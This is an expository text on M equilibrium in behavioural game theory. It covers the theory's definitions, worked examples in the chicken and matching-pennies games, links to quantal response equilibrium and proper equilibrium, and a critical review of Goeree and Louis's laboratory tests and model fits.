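The area of a theory depends on how the researcher lists the possible outcomes. If a theory predicts one of two options and 80 per cent of people choose it, its score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the experimenter adds eight absurd options that nobody picks, the score rises to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, though the theory is no better. Similarly, in a traveller's dilemma, the prediction of 180 has an area of 1/121 if the possible claims are in single cents and 1/3 if they are in steps of 60 cents. Scores are therefore easiest to compare between theories of the same game, with the same list of outcomes.

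Selten's measure also counts every miss equally. In Cueva's data, selfishness predicts cooperating as first mover and always defecting as second mover, because enough second movers return cooperation to make cooperating first profitable. Thirty-two people defected in all three decisions and seven cooperated in all three. Both groups count as misses, although defecting throughout is much closer to selfish play. The version of selfishness that allows for errors assigns a probability of up to 41 per cent to defecting throughout, but never more than 12.5 per cent to cooperating throughout. Measures based on the distance between prediction and behaviour, such as completeness (discussed in a later section), also score a near miss better than a distant one.

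## M equilibrium: definition, worked example and size

Rationalizability and curb sets drop the assumption that beliefs are correct, and quantal response equilibrium (QRE) drops the assumption that players best respond. The belief experiments count against both assumptions. M equilibrium, which Goeree and Louis published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021, drops both. It pairs a set of choice frequencies with a set of beliefs, and both sets follow from the payoff table alone, with no parameters to estimate.

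### Three aims and two inequalities

Goeree and Louis looked for the weakest assumptions that agree with the evidence and that an experiment could still refute. They wanted choices to be monotone, meaning that players choose an option more often when they expect it to pay more. They wanted beliefs to be consequentially unbiased, meaning that beliefs may be wrong as long as they rank a player's options by expected payoff in the same order as the opponents' actual behaviour does. They also wanted the theory to predict every combination of choices and beliefs that meets these conditions, because choices and stated beliefs vary between people and, for the same person, between rounds.

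Let σⱼ be the probability with which a player chooses option *j*. Let πⱼ(ω) be the option's expected payoff given the player's beliefs, and πⱼ(σ) its expected payoff given how the others really play. For every player and every pair of options *j* and *k*:

1. if πⱼ(ω) < πₖ(ω), then σⱼ < σₖ (monotonicity);
2. πⱼ(ω) < πₖ(ω) if and only if πⱼ(σ) < πₖ(σ) (consequential unbiasedness).

An M equilibrium consists of a choice set and a belief set. Every combination of choices in the choice set satisfies both conditions with every combination of beliefs in the belief set, and neither set can grow without breaking them. The conditions apply to choices that give every option some probability. Goeree and Louis then add the points on the edges of the sets, so the choice set can include choices made with probability one.

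Together the two conditions imply that players choose an option more often if it actually pays more. Goeree and Louis, in *Online Appendices B–G for M Equilibrium*, compare this with Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by any change of strategy. In an M equilibrium, no player can gain by reassigning the same probabilities to different options. Someone who chooses one option 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent would not earn more by swapping the two figures, but might earn more by always choosing the first option.

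In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Any belief about the other player therefore leads to the correct ranking of the options, so the belief set contains all possible beliefs. The choice set contains every case in which both players defect more than half the time.

The word "equilibrium" implies that behaviour has settled, for instance towards the end of an experiment. In M equilibrium, players' choices and beliefs may still change from round to round, as long as they remain in the same pair of sets.

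### The chicken game

Goeree and Louis illustrate the theory with an asymmetric game of chicken. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 0, 0 | 6, 1 |
| **Row: B** | 1, 10 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that Column plays A and *q* the probability that Row does. Row expects 6(1 − *p*) from A and *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p* from B, so A is better for Row if *p* is below 4/5. Column expects 10(1 − *q*) from A and 2 − *q* from B, so A is better for Column if *q* is below 8/9.

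The options can rank in four ways for the two players. For each ranking, we need the values of *p* and *q* that produce it and also give each player's better option a probability above one half.

| Better option | Payoffs require | Monotonicity requires | Choice set | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for both | *p* < 4/5, *q* < 8/9 | *p* > 1/2, *q* > 1/2 | *p* from 1/2 to 4/5, *q* from 1/2 to 8/9 | 11.7% |
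| A for Row, B for Column | *p* < 4/5, *q* > 8/9 | *p* < 1/2, *q* > 1/2 | *p* below 1/2, *q* above 8/9 | 5.6% |
| B for Row, A for Column | *p* > 4/5, *q* < 8/9 | *p* > 1/2, *q* < 1/2 | *p* above 4/5, *q* below 1/2 | 10.0% |
| B for both | *p* > 4/5, *q* > 8/9 | *p* < 1/2, *q* < 1/2 | none | 0% |

The areas are shares of the square of all possible pairs of *p* and *q*. The first area, for example, is (4/5 − 1/2) × (8/9 − 1/2) = 0.117. Together, the three sets cover 27.2 per cent of the square.

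The game has three Nash equilibria, and each is a corner of one of the sets. In two of them, one player always chooses A and the other always chooses B. In the third, Row plays A with probability 8/9 and Column plays it with probability 4/5, so both are indifferent between A and B.

The belief sets are larger than the choice sets:

| Better option | Row's belief that Column plays A | Column's belief that Row plays A | Area of belief set |
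|---|---|---|---|
| A for both | below 4/5 | below 8/9 | 71.1% |
| A for Row, B for Column | below 4/5 | above 8/9 | 8.9% |
| B for Row, A for Column | above 4/5 | below 8/9 | 17.8% |

A belief only has to be on the correct side of the point of indifference, whereas a choice probability must also be on the correct side of one half. If Column plays A 70 per cent of the time, a Row player who expects 10 per cent is wrong by 60 points but still ranks A above B, so this belief is consistent with M equilibrium. A belief of 85 per cent is not, even though it is wrong by only 15 points, because it leads Row to rank B above A. Beliefs that make B look better to both players, which cover the remaining 2.2 per cent of the square, belong to no M equilibrium.

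The inequalities place no restriction on options that pay the same. If *q* is 8/9, Column may choose A with any probability up to 4/5, because above that Row would no longer prefer A. These points form a line that joins the first two choice sets. A similar line joins the first and third sets where *p* is 4/5. The mixed Nash equilibrium, where both players are indifferent, is an M equilibrium by itself. The two lines and this point have no area.

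In some games the only M equilibrium is a single point. One example is ordinary matching pennies, with equal prizes, where someone must be choosing the worse option more often unless both players choose each option half the time. In Ochs's version, the M choice set is the region that regular QRE allows, which covers 15 per cent of all combinations. The belief set covers 40 per cent, because row players need only put the probability of Left above 20 per cent, and column players the probability of Up above 50 per cent.

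### Games with three options

The six strict rankings of three options by probability divide the triangle of mixed strategies into six equal parts. Goeree and Louis's example is a symmetric game with the options R, B and Y. The table shows the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| **B** | 8 | 8 | 2 |
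| **Y** | 4 | 4 | 5 |

If both roles have the same choice frequencies, we can check each ranking in one triangle. Suppose players choose R most often, then Y, then B. Y must then pay more than B, which happens only if players choose Y more than 4/7 of the time. But then R cannot be the most common choice, so there is no M equilibrium with this ranking. Three of the six rankings fail in this way, and these are the other three:

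| Ranking of choices and payoffs | Choice set, share of triangle | Belief set, share of triangle |
|---|---|---|
| R, then B, then Y | 13.3% | 48.3% |
| B, then R, then Y | 15.7% | 33.3% |
| Y, then R, then B | 1.9% | 5.6% |

It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose R, for everyone to choose B, or for everyone to choose Y, and each of the three sets contains one of these equilibria. M equilibrium therefore does not predict which option will be most common, but it does rule out some patterns, such as R being the most common choice and B the least.

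Plotting the sets in a single triangle makes them look larger than they are. If the two players' frequencies can differ, a set that fills one sixth of the triangle corresponds to only 1/36 of all possible combinations of their frequencies.

The same procedure works for any finite game. Three options can be ranked in thirteen ways: six with no tie, six with one tie and one with all three equal. A computer can therefore go through every combination of rankings and solve a finite list of inequalities for each. Finding a typical QRE requires a numerical search.

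### How large the sets can be

A player with *K* options can rank them strictly in *K*! = *K* × (*K* − 1) × … × 1 ways, and each ranking covers 1/*K*! of that player's mixed strategies. Each player's ranking is fixed within an M equilibrium, so the choice set can cover at most the product of 1/*K*! across all players. Together, the choice sets in a game can cover at most 1/*K*! for the player with the most options, because the other players' choices fix the ranking of a player's payoffs and only 1/*K*! of that player's mixed strategies follow that ranking.

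| Game | Largest possible choice set | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, two options each | 25% | 50% |
| Two players, three options each | 2.8% | 16.7% |
| Three players, three options each | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| Two players, four options each | 0.2% | 4.2% |

Belief sets have no such limit, as the prisoner's dilemma shows.

These limits show that the theory can fail, but a test should usually use the total area of its sets, because M equilibrium does not predict which one players will reach. A researcher who counts a hit in any set should subtract the area of all of them in Selten's measure of predictive success. The effort game from the first section, where high effort is better if the other worker is more than 60 per cent likely to choose it, has two sets. In one, both workers choose high effort more than 60 per cent of the time, and in the other, both choose it less than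 half the time. The sets cover 16 and 25 per cent of the area, or 41 per cent in total. The beliefs of Mailath's Bruce, who expects high effort, and Sheila, who expects low effort, belong to neither set.

In most larger games the total size of the sets is well below its limit. If we draw all the payoffs independently at random, the chance that the probabilities of a player with *K* options have the same ranking as their payoffs is 1/*K*!. The chance that this holds for every player is the product of these fractions. With two players and three options each, the sets therefore cover on average only 2.8 per cent of all combinations of probabilities.

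Almost every game has at least one choice set with some area. If everyone chooses each option with equal probability, each player's options have a strict ranking unless two of them have the same expected payoff. Small changes in behaviour do not alter this ranking, so players can choose better options slightly more often and satisfy monotonicity. In the chicken game, Row's expected payoff against random play is 3 from A and 1.5 from B, while Column's is 5 from A and 1.5 from B. These rankings give the first choice set, which extends from the centre of the square. The argument also means that M equilibrium almost always allows nearly random play, however large the payoff differences are. This is one reason Goeree and García-Pola later argued that its sets can be too large.

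### Why the choice sets match QRE and properness

Goeree and Louis's main theorem links M equilibrium to two older theories that assume correct beliefs, regular QRE (the version that requires monotonicity) and Myerson's ε-properness. A profile is ε-proper if players choose a worse option at most ε times as often as a better one. Myerson's proper equilibrium is the limit of such profiles as ε shrinks to zero, but the theorem allows any ε below 1, so mistakes can be common.

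According to the theorem, for almost every profile that gives all options some probability, the following statements are equivalent:

- The profile belongs to an M choice set.
- It is ε-proper for some ε between 0 and 1.
- It is a QRE for some regular way of responding to payoffs.

"Almost every" means that the exceptions have no area, and for QRE the theorem also excludes some unusual games with many ties. Smith's *To QRE or not to QRE* (2025) reports that the published article states the link to QRE for "colourable" sets, in which options with equal payoffs also have equal probabilities. On the lines in the chicken game, however, a player may choose one of two equally good options far more often than the other, which no regular QRE allows.

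At one point in the first choice set of the chicken game, Row plays A 60 per cent of the time and Column plays A 70 per cent of the time. Row's expected payoffs are 1.8 for A and 1.3 for B, and Column's are 4 for A and 1.4 for B. Row chooses the worse option 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 times as often as the better one, and Column does so 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 times as often. The profile is therefore ε-proper with ε = 0.67, the larger of the two ratios. Any profile in a choice set is likewise ε-proper for some ε below 1, because players choose worse options less often than better ones and ε can be set to the largest ratio.

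To show that the profile is also a QRE, Goeree and Louis construct a response rule that produces it. For Row, they draw a rising curve through the points (1.3, 0.4) and (1.8, 0.6), where the first number is an option's payoff and the second is its probability in the profile. Row then chooses each option with a probability proportional to the curve's height at its payoff. Since 0.4 and 0.6 add up to 1, the rule gives exactly these probabilities. Column's rule uses a similar curve. Both rules satisfy the conditions for regular QRE because the curves are positive, continuous and rising.

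The logit version of QRE cannot produce this profile with the same precision λ for both players, because Row's choices imply λ = ln(0.6/0.4)/0.5 = 0.81 and Column's imply λ = ln(0.7/0.3)/2.6 = 0.33. Regular QRE allows many response rules, and their equilibria together fill the M choice sets.

Haile and colleagues objected that QRE can fit anything. Goeree and Louis argue that this objection fails once we assume monotonicity, because the limits on the size of M choice sets then apply to all regular QRE together.

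The theorem also limits what M equilibrium can add to a study that records only choices. M equilibrium lets beliefs be wrong, but its choice sets are together no larger than the set of all regular QRE, apart from a set of points with zero area. An experiment must record beliefs to tell the two theories apart. At the profile above, QRE requires Row to expect A from Column exactly 70 per cent of the time, while M equilibrium allows any expectation below 80 per cent. Logit QRE is much narrower than regular QRE, and choices alone can contradict it.

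### Which Nash equilibria belong to the sets

Every proper equilibrium lies in some M choice set, as do some Nash equilibria that are not proper. Smith checked the two-by-two games and found that a Nash equilibrium can lie outside the sets only if some player has an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse.

The chain-store game shows both cases. Acquiescing gives the incumbent a higher expected payoff whenever there is any chance of entry, so monotonicity requires the incumbent to fight less than half the time. The entrant does better by staying out if the chance of a fight is above 1/3. There are therefore two choice sets. In one, the entrant usually enters and the incumbent fights less than a third of the time. In the other, the entrant usually stays out and the incumbent fights between a third and half of the time. The equilibrium in which the incumbent would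 certainly fight lies outside both sets. But the edge of the second set includes equilibria in which the entrant always stays out because the incumbent would fight, say, 40 per cent of the time. Trembling-hand perfection rejects these equilibria because it allows the incumbent to fight only as a rare mistake.

M equilibrium also suggests a new refinement of Nash equilibrium. Goeree and Louis call an equilibrium profect if it is the limit of profiles in which mistakes become rare and worse mistakes are always less likely than milder ones. This condition is weaker than properness but stronger than trembling-hand perfection, so every proper equilibrium is profect and every profect equilibrium is perfect. Their example is this symmetric game, again with the payoffs to the player who chooses the row:

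| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | −17 |
| **Y** | −17 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose both players intend to choose R but sometimes choose B by mistake, with probability *b*, or Y, with probability *y*. The expected payoff is then 1 − *b* from R and 1 − 18*y* from B, so R is better if *y* is more than *b*/18. Choosing Y against R loses 18, so players should make this mistake less often than they choose B, but not necessarily 18 times less often. If *y* is half of *b*, for example, R is the best choice, and the equilibrium is perfect. Properness requires *y* to become vanishingly small relative to *b*, which makes B better than R and rules out the equilibrium.

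| Both players' strategy | Perfect | Profect | Proper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always R | yes | yes | no |
| Always B | yes | no | no |
| Always Y | yes | no | no |
| R 5%, B 90%, Y 5% | yes | yes | yes |

The only proper equilibrium is the mixed one, and players would adopt it only if their beliefs matched its three percentages exactly. R is the best choice for a large range of beliefs. Goeree and Louis therefore argue that profectness is the more reasonable condition here, although it also allows the mixed equilibrium.

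Velez and Brown (2023), in *The Foundations of Empirical Equilibrium*, study a closely related refinement that keeps only the Nash equilibria that are limits of regular QRE as players become increasingly sophisticated.

### μ equilibrium, a version to fit to data

Goeree and Louis introduce μ (mu) equilibrium, which predicts particular frequencies and so, unlike a set, can be fitted to data in the way that logit QRE can. Each player has a fixed list of probabilities, such as 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and gives the largest to the option that pays most, the next largest to the second best, and so on. A player who is indifferent between two options may assign their probabilities in either order or use any mixture of the two assignments.

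Every finite game has a profile in which each player's assignment is correct, given what the others do. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. If the probabilities on each player's list are all positive and all different, such a profile satisfies monotonicity, so it belongs to an M choice set. Therefore every finite game has an M equilibrium, including games with ties where no choice set has any area.

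In the version with one parameter, the probabilities are in the ratio 1 : ε : ε² and so on. If ε is 1, players choose at random. If it is 0, they always best respond. With ε = 1/2 and three options, players choose the best 4/7 of the time, the next 2/7 and the worst 1/7. These are the predictions for the chicken game when both players have the same ε:

| ε | Row plays A | Column plays A |
|---|---|---|
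| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.25 | anything from 20% to 80% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.1 | 9%, 91% or 89% | 91%, 9% or 80%, respectively |
| 0 | 0%, 100% or 89% | 100%, 0% or 80%, respectively |

When players err often, both mostly choose A. As errors become rarer, Column chooses A more often, and once Column does so more than 80 per cent of the time, Row does better with B. When ε falls below 1/8, the other two equilibria also become possible. If Row and Column can have different values of ε, the predictions cover all three choice sets.

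The model has practical advantages over logit QRE. It has exact solutions, its predictions do not change if we multiply all payoffs by ten, and a range of beliefs supports each prediction. It can also predict several patterns of behaviour for the same ε, so it can account for differences between people without giving them different error rates.

Its weakness is that it uses only the ranking of payoffs. It predicts that a player with two options chooses the worse one equally often whether the mistake costs a cent or ten dollars, but the belief experiments that Goeree and Louis cite found that people make costly mistakes less often. Goeree and Louis say that they chose the one-parameter form because it comes from a well-known refinement, and they doubt that it fits best.

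### Whether the theory explains play or only bounds it

M equilibrium predicts little about how often people will choose a particular option. In the chicken game, the three sets together allow Row and Column each to choose A with any probability from 0 to 100 per cent. The theory rules out only some combinations of these probabilities. It does not predict where in a set behaviour will be, or whether behaviour will change when payoffs change but the sets stay the same.

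Goeree and Louis accept that these restrictions are weak. They see the theory as a baseline, and researchers can add assumptions to get sharper predictions, as they do themselves with μ equilibrium. They also argue that theorists assume correct beliefs mainly to complete their models, and that more specific theories of how people form beliefs are unlikely to be even approximately right. M equilibrium therefore takes no position on how beliefs form.

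M equilibrium may explain why wrong beliefs last. If correcting a belief would not change how a player ranks their options, the player has little reason to correct it. This is plausible when people learn only from their earnings. It is less plausible when they see their opponents' choices after every round, because they then have direct evidence against the belief.

Goeree and Louis think the theory is most informative when it fails, because its assumptions are so weak. Suppose that in the chicken game Column plays A 70 per cent of the time but Row plays it only 30 per cent of the time. Row would earn more from A, so this combination lies outside every choice set. If the row players say they expect Column to play A more than 80 per cent of the time, their choices are sensible given their beliefs, but the beliefs are misleading, and consequential unbiasedness has failed. If they expect less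 than 80 per cent, monotonicity has failed. The row players may also care about more than their own payoffs. Goeree and Louis would then recalculate the sets with a formula for social preferences, which is reasonable if separate evidence supports the formula.

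## Laboratory tests of M equilibrium

Goeree and Louis tested M equilibrium on nine two-player games. They ran the sessions at the University of Cyprus in September and October 2018 (Goeree and Louis, 2021, *Data and code for: M Equilibrium*). Each session had 16 people, who played each two-option game for 8 rounds and each three-option game for 15. Nobody met the same opponent twice in the same game, so in a 15-round game everyone played everyone else once.

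In every round, players chose an option, stated the percentage chance they gave to each of the opponent's options, and then saw the opponent's choice. A computer picked either the game or the belief question for payment, with equal probability. Players earned 1 euro for every 250 points, plus 5 euros for taking part.

### Five games with the same prediction

The first experiment used five versions of matching pennies. The row player's payoff comes first.

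| Game | Row A, Column A | Row A, Column B | Row B, Column A | Row B, Column B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20, 10 | 10, 60 | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |
| 2 | 60, 10 | 10, 60 | 50, 20 | 20, 10 |
| 3 | 60, 50 | 10, 100 | 50, 20 | 20, 10 |
| 4 | 60, 50 | 10, 100 | 50, 60 | 20, 50 |
| 5 | 60, 50 | 50, 100 | 50, 60 | 60, 50 |

The payoffs differ between games, but the gains from switching are the same in every game. Row gains 10 by choosing A instead of B if Column chooses A, and loses 10 if Column chooses B. Column loses 50 by choosing A instead of B if Row chooses A, and gains 10 if Row chooses B.

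Let *p* be the probability that Column chooses A and *q* the probability that Row does. The expected payoff from A exceeds that from B by 20*p* − 10 points for Row and by 10 − 60*q* points for Column. Both players are indifferent only at *p* = 1/2 and *q* = 1/6, which is the only Nash equilibrium of each of the five games. Logit QRE depends only on these payoff differences, so for a given precision it also predicts the same behaviour in every game. Level-k does too, because the best response to any given belief is the same in all five games.

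M equilibrium has a single choice set here. Suppose A were better for Row. Then *p* would be above 1/2 and Row would choose A more than half the time, but that would make B better for Column and put *p* below 1/2. B must therefore be better for Row, so *p* and *q* are both below 1/2. Nor can *q* be below 1/6, because A would then be better for Column and *p* would be above 1/2. The choice set therefore runs from 0 to 1/2 for *p* and from 1/6 to 1/2 for *q*, which is 16.7 per cent of all combinations. The belief set covers 41.7 per cent, because it requires only that Row expect Column to choose A less than half the time and that Column expect Row to choose A more than a sixth of the time.

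In all five games, the average choices were inside the choice set and the average beliefs were inside the belief set. The hit rate is therefore 100 per cent, and Selten's measure of predictive success is 0.83. Goeree and Louis report that the results hardly change if they use only the second half of the rounds or only the last round.

In the tests in Goeree and Louis's appendix, however, average choices differed significantly in 7 of the 10 pairs of games and average beliefs in 8. Average beliefs also differed from average choices in every game, and people in the same role differed from each other. Goeree and Louis conclude that the results contradict Nash equilibrium, level-k, the cognitive hierarchy and logit QRE, including versions of logit QRE in which precision varies between people.

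M equilibrium is consistent with these differences but does not predict them, because its sets are also identical in all five games. Regular QRE allows the same set of choices as M equilibrium. The choices are therefore evidence against logit QRE but not against QRE in general. Only the gap between beliefs and choices favours M equilibrium over both logit and regular QRE.

Social preferences could also explain why play differed across the games. Game 5 is game 1 with 40 points added to every payoff of both players, so the gap between the two players' payoffs is the same in every cell. Neither choices nor beliefs differed significantly between these two games (*p* = 0.09 and 0.64). In games 2, 3 and 4, the added points change the gaps. A player with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences would therefore treat games 1 and 5 as equivalent but not the other three, and Nash equilibrium with such preferences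 would no longer predict the same play in all five.

Row players best responded to their stated beliefs in 55 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the game, and column players in 66 to 75 per cent. Random choice would give 50 per cent. The low rates for row players are less surprising given how little they stood to gain. A row player who thinks Column will choose A 30 per cent of the time gains 4 points, or 1.6 cents, by choosing B, and the game counts for payment only half the time. A column player who thinks Row will choose A 40 per cent of the time gains 14 points by choosing B. The belief questions may also have affected column players, since Rutstrom and Wilcox found that such questions changed the play of people whose payoffs were strongly asymmetric.

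### One Nash equilibrium, four M equilibria

The next two games, DS1 and DS2, are symmetric and have three options. These are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row, with DS1 first and DS2 second:

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 80 / 75 | 30 / 5 | 20 / 190 |
| **B** | 160 / 155 | 30 / 5 | 10 / 180 |
| **Y** | 10 / 5 | 40 / 15 | 30 / 200 |

Each column of DS2 is the same column of DS1 with a constant added, so the gains from switching are again identical. Choosing B 48 per cent of the time and Y 52 per cent earns slightly more than R whatever the other player does (in DS1, 82 versus 80, 35.2 versus 30, and 20.4 versus 20). Once R is deleted, Y is always better than B. Repeated deletion therefore leaves Y as the only rationalizable choice, and both players choosing Y is the only Nash equilibrium. Few people are likely to notice that R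 can be deleted, though, because this requires comparing it with a precise mixture of B and Y.

There are four M equilibria. If both roles have the same choice frequencies, we can work out their sizes from the payoff table:

| Ranking of choices and payoffs | Choice set, share of triangle | Belief set, share of triangle |
|---|---|---|
| B, then R, then Y | 15.1% | 76.6% |
| B, then Y, then R | 3.2% | 6.2% |
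| Y, then B, then R | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| Y, then R, then B | 1.1% | 11.1% |

The first ranking has such a large belief set because the payoffs have that ranking whenever the other player chooses R more than one time in eight. The Nash equilibrium is a corner of the last choice set.

Goeree and Louis ran two sessions of each game, with 480 choices per game. In DS1, average play was in the first choice set, far from the Nash equilibrium. In DS2, it was outside all four sets.

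### Did the players in DS2 fail to coordinate?

Goeree and Louis argue that the average in DS2 is misleading because different players were in different M equilibria. To support this, they sort the stated beliefs into clusters with the *k*-means algorithm. The algorithm starts with *k* points, assigns each observation to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its observations, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. They then calculate the average choice that went with the beliefs in each cluster. If a cluster's beliefs belong to one of the belief sets, its choices should be in the corresponding choice set.

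In DS1, most beliefs and the matching choices belonged to the first M equilibrium. The two clusters with other beliefs had average choices very close to the sets that matched those beliefs. Beliefs in DS2 were more spread out, but in five of the seven clusters the average choices were inside the matching set or very close to it. In one of those five, subjects essentially played the M equilibrium that contains the Nash equilibrium.

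Goeree and Louis conjecture that the levels of the payoffs explain the difference. In DS1, Y never pays more than 40, while B can pay 160, so the first M equilibrium stands out. In DS2, each option can pay between 5 and about 200, and no M equilibrium particularly stands out. M equilibrium cannot account for an effect of payoff levels, because adding a constant to a column does not change the sets it predicts.

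The cluster analysis is weak evidence for the theory. Goeree and Louis chose the number of clusters after seeing the data, at the point where adding more no longer reduced the error much, and "very close" is a looser standard than being inside a set. More importantly, matching choices to beliefs within a cluster tests monotonicity, but not whether the options rank the same under those beliefs as under the opponents' actual behaviour.

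This second condition is likely to fail if people in one room are in different M equilibria. Suppose that half the players choose R, B and Y with probabilities of 20, 70 and 10 per cent, and the other half with probabilities of 6, 4 and 90 per cent. Each half is inside one of the four choice sets, but everyone plays against the whole room, which chooses R 13 per cent of the time, B 37 and Y 50. Against that mix, B earns over 5 points more than either R or Y. People who expect mostly Y and therefore think that Y earns most are wrong, so their beliefs are not consequentially unbiased. Goeree and Louis call this strategic miscoordination. It is a failure of M equilibrium, even though people still act sensibly on their beliefs.

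Goeree and Louis then recalculated the sets with different assumptions about the players' preferences. They used a formula by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which players put a weight of 1/3 on the other's payoff when they are ahead and −1/7 when they are behind. With the new sets, every cluster's choices were in the set that matched its beliefs, in both games. But Goeree and Louis made this change after the original predictions had failed, and the experiment did not measure these preferences separately.

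The new preferences also make the games much less interesting. In DS2, choosing Y against B pays 15 while the opponent gets 180. Under Charness and Rabin's formula this is worth −8.6, less than the 5 from choosing B against B. Everyone choosing B therefore becomes a Nash equilibrium, alongside everyone choosing Y. In DS1, B and Y are both worth 30 against B, so everyone choosing B is an equilibrium there too. Nash equilibrium can then account for a coordination problem without M equilibrium. The two games are also no longer equivalent, so logit QRE with the same preferences could predict different play in each.

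### A region that logit QRE cannot reach

Goeree and Louis designed another symmetric game, which they call "no logit", so that one of its M equilibria lies beyond the reach of logit QRE:

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| **B** | 500 | 40 | 0 |
| **Y** | 50 | 61 | 30 |

Everyone choosing Y is again the only Nash equilibrium, and there are again four M equilibria. B is the most common choice in the two with the largest choice sets, which cover 14.6 and 12.1 per cent of the triangle. The second most common choice is R in one and Y in the other.

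Logit QRE cannot reach the region in which R is the second most common choice. As the precision λ rises from zero, its predictions follow a single path from random choice to the Nash equilibrium, and the path begins with Y more common than R. To enter that region, the path would have to pass through a point where R and Y are equally common. Logit QRE gives two options the same probability only if their expected payoffs are equal, but Y has a slightly higher expected payoff whenever R and Y are equally common.

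Goeree and Louis found that 62 per cent of choices were in this region. A single choice cannot lie in a region of the triangle, so the figure must be for clusters of choices whose average lies there. Most of the other choices belonged to the M equilibrium in which Y comes second, which Goeree and Louis take as further evidence of miscoordination.

Logit QRE clearly fails to describe these players, but its failed prediction depends on a very small payoff difference. When R and Y are equally common, Y's payoff exceeds R's by less than one point, in a game where the largest payoff is 500. Logit QRE can therefore predict that R is almost as common as Y, but not that R is more common. Other regular QRE can predict either order, since together they fill the M choice sets.

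### The Kohlberg-Mertens game

The last game comes from Kohlberg and Mertens, who proposed stable sets:

| | Other plays R | Other plays B | Other plays Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 120 | 90 | 60 |
| **B** | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| **Y** | 120 | 90 | 30 |

The game has six pure-strategy Nash equilibria, and mixtures connect them in a circle. The economist Andrew McLennan predicted in 2016 that people would not keep repeating any one of them. M equilibrium has only one symmetric choice set with nonzero area. It contains every mix of choices in which R is the most common and B the least, and covers a sixth of the triangle. The belief set covers two thirds, because players need only expect Y to be chosen less than twice as often as R.

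Goeree and Louis ran one session with 16 people and found average choices close to R. M equilibrium's choice and belief sets captured virtually all the observed choices and beliefs. Beliefs were much more spread out than choices, and players thought Y was the least likely choice, although the choice set requires Y to be more common than B. M equilibrium allows this kind of harmless error, but QRE does not.

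Goeree and Louis present this as a case where M equilibrium predicts better than classical theory. It does improve on McLennan's prediction, but Selten's older trembling-hand refinement predicts choices equally well. R is never worse than B or Y and sometimes better, so B and Y are weakly dominated, and everyone choosing R is the only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. The logit QRE path also stays inside the M choice set and ends at R.

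### Fitting μ equilibrium and logit QRE

Goeree and Louis also compared μ equilibrium, the one-parameter version of their theory, with logit QRE on the four three-option games. We can convert the log-likelihoods they report into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the choices people made. Uniformly random choice would give each option 33 per cent.

| Game | Choices | Logit QRE: λ | Logit QRE: probability | μ equilibrium: ε | μ equilibrium: probability |
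|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1 | 480 | 0.038 | 38% | 0.38 | 41% |
| DS2 | 480 | 0 | 33% | 0.38 | 39% |
| No logit | 480 | 0.008 | 36% | 0.52 | 38% |
| Kohlberg-Mertens | 240 | 0.070 | 47% | 0.29 | 48% |
| All four together | 1,680 | 0.013 | 35% | 0.38 | 40% |

They then used the value fitted to each game to predict the other three, giving twelve comparisons. μ equilibrium did better than random choice in eleven of them. Logit QRE did better in four, worse in five and the same in three. The three ties occur because logit QRE fits DS2 best at λ = 0, which means random choice. Fitted values of λ predict other games badly partly because payoff sizes differ. A precision that suits payoffs of up to 160 implies extreme behaviour when one payoff is 500. μ equilibrium avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of payoffs.

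The comparison favours μ equilibrium in another way. For any λ, logit QRE makes one prediction in these games, and it applies to everyone. μ equilibrium can make several for the same ε, and Goeree and Louis matched each person in each game to the one closest to that person's own choices. With ε = 0.384, the value for all four games together, there are five predictions for DS1 and DS2:

| Prediction | R | B | Y |
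|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 65% | 22% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% | 25% |
| 4 | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| 5 | 10% | 25% | 65% |

Someone who mostly chose B gets one of the first three predictions, and someone who mostly chose Y gets one of the last two. There are three predictions for the "no logit" game and one for the Kohlberg-Mertens game. The tests on other games work the same way, so they test the value of ε without forecasting each person's choices.

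One of the twelve comparisons shows how much the matching matters. The ε fitted to the "no logit" game is 0.52, which is high enough to leave only one prediction in the DS games. μ equilibrium then fits DS1 almost exactly as well as logit QRE fitted to that game, but fits DS2 worse than random choice.

A fairer method would treat a person's possible equilibria as equally likely in advance and average their likelihoods instead of choosing the best one. Averaging over *n* equilibria lowers a person's likelihood by a factor of at most *n*. With five equilibria in each DS game, three in the "no logit" game and 15 choices per person, the overall probability for μ equilibrium would fall from 40 per cent to no less than about 37. Logit QRE has 35 per cent, so the advantage of μ equilibrium does not come entirely from choosing each person's equilibrium after seeing their choices. People differed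 in persistent ways that a single prediction misses. But a version of logit QRE that allows each person a different precision could also capture some of these differences, and Goeree and Louis did not fit one to these four games.

The 1,680 choices also provide less evidence than 1,680 independent choices would, because players in a session see and respond to each other's choices. The data come from only seven independent groups, two for each of the first three games and one for the Kohlberg-Mertens game.

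### Independent evidence

Every group that has tested M equilibrium directly appears to have included one of the theory's authors. Smith noted in 2025 that no one had substantially compared it with QRE outside the paper that introduced it. Goeree and Bernardo García-Pola ran a second set of 13 games and reported that regular QRE captured none of the data in three of them. In two of those three, the M choice sets are the same as the regular QRE sets, so M equilibrium failed there too. Goeree and García-Pola proposed S equilibrium as an alternative.

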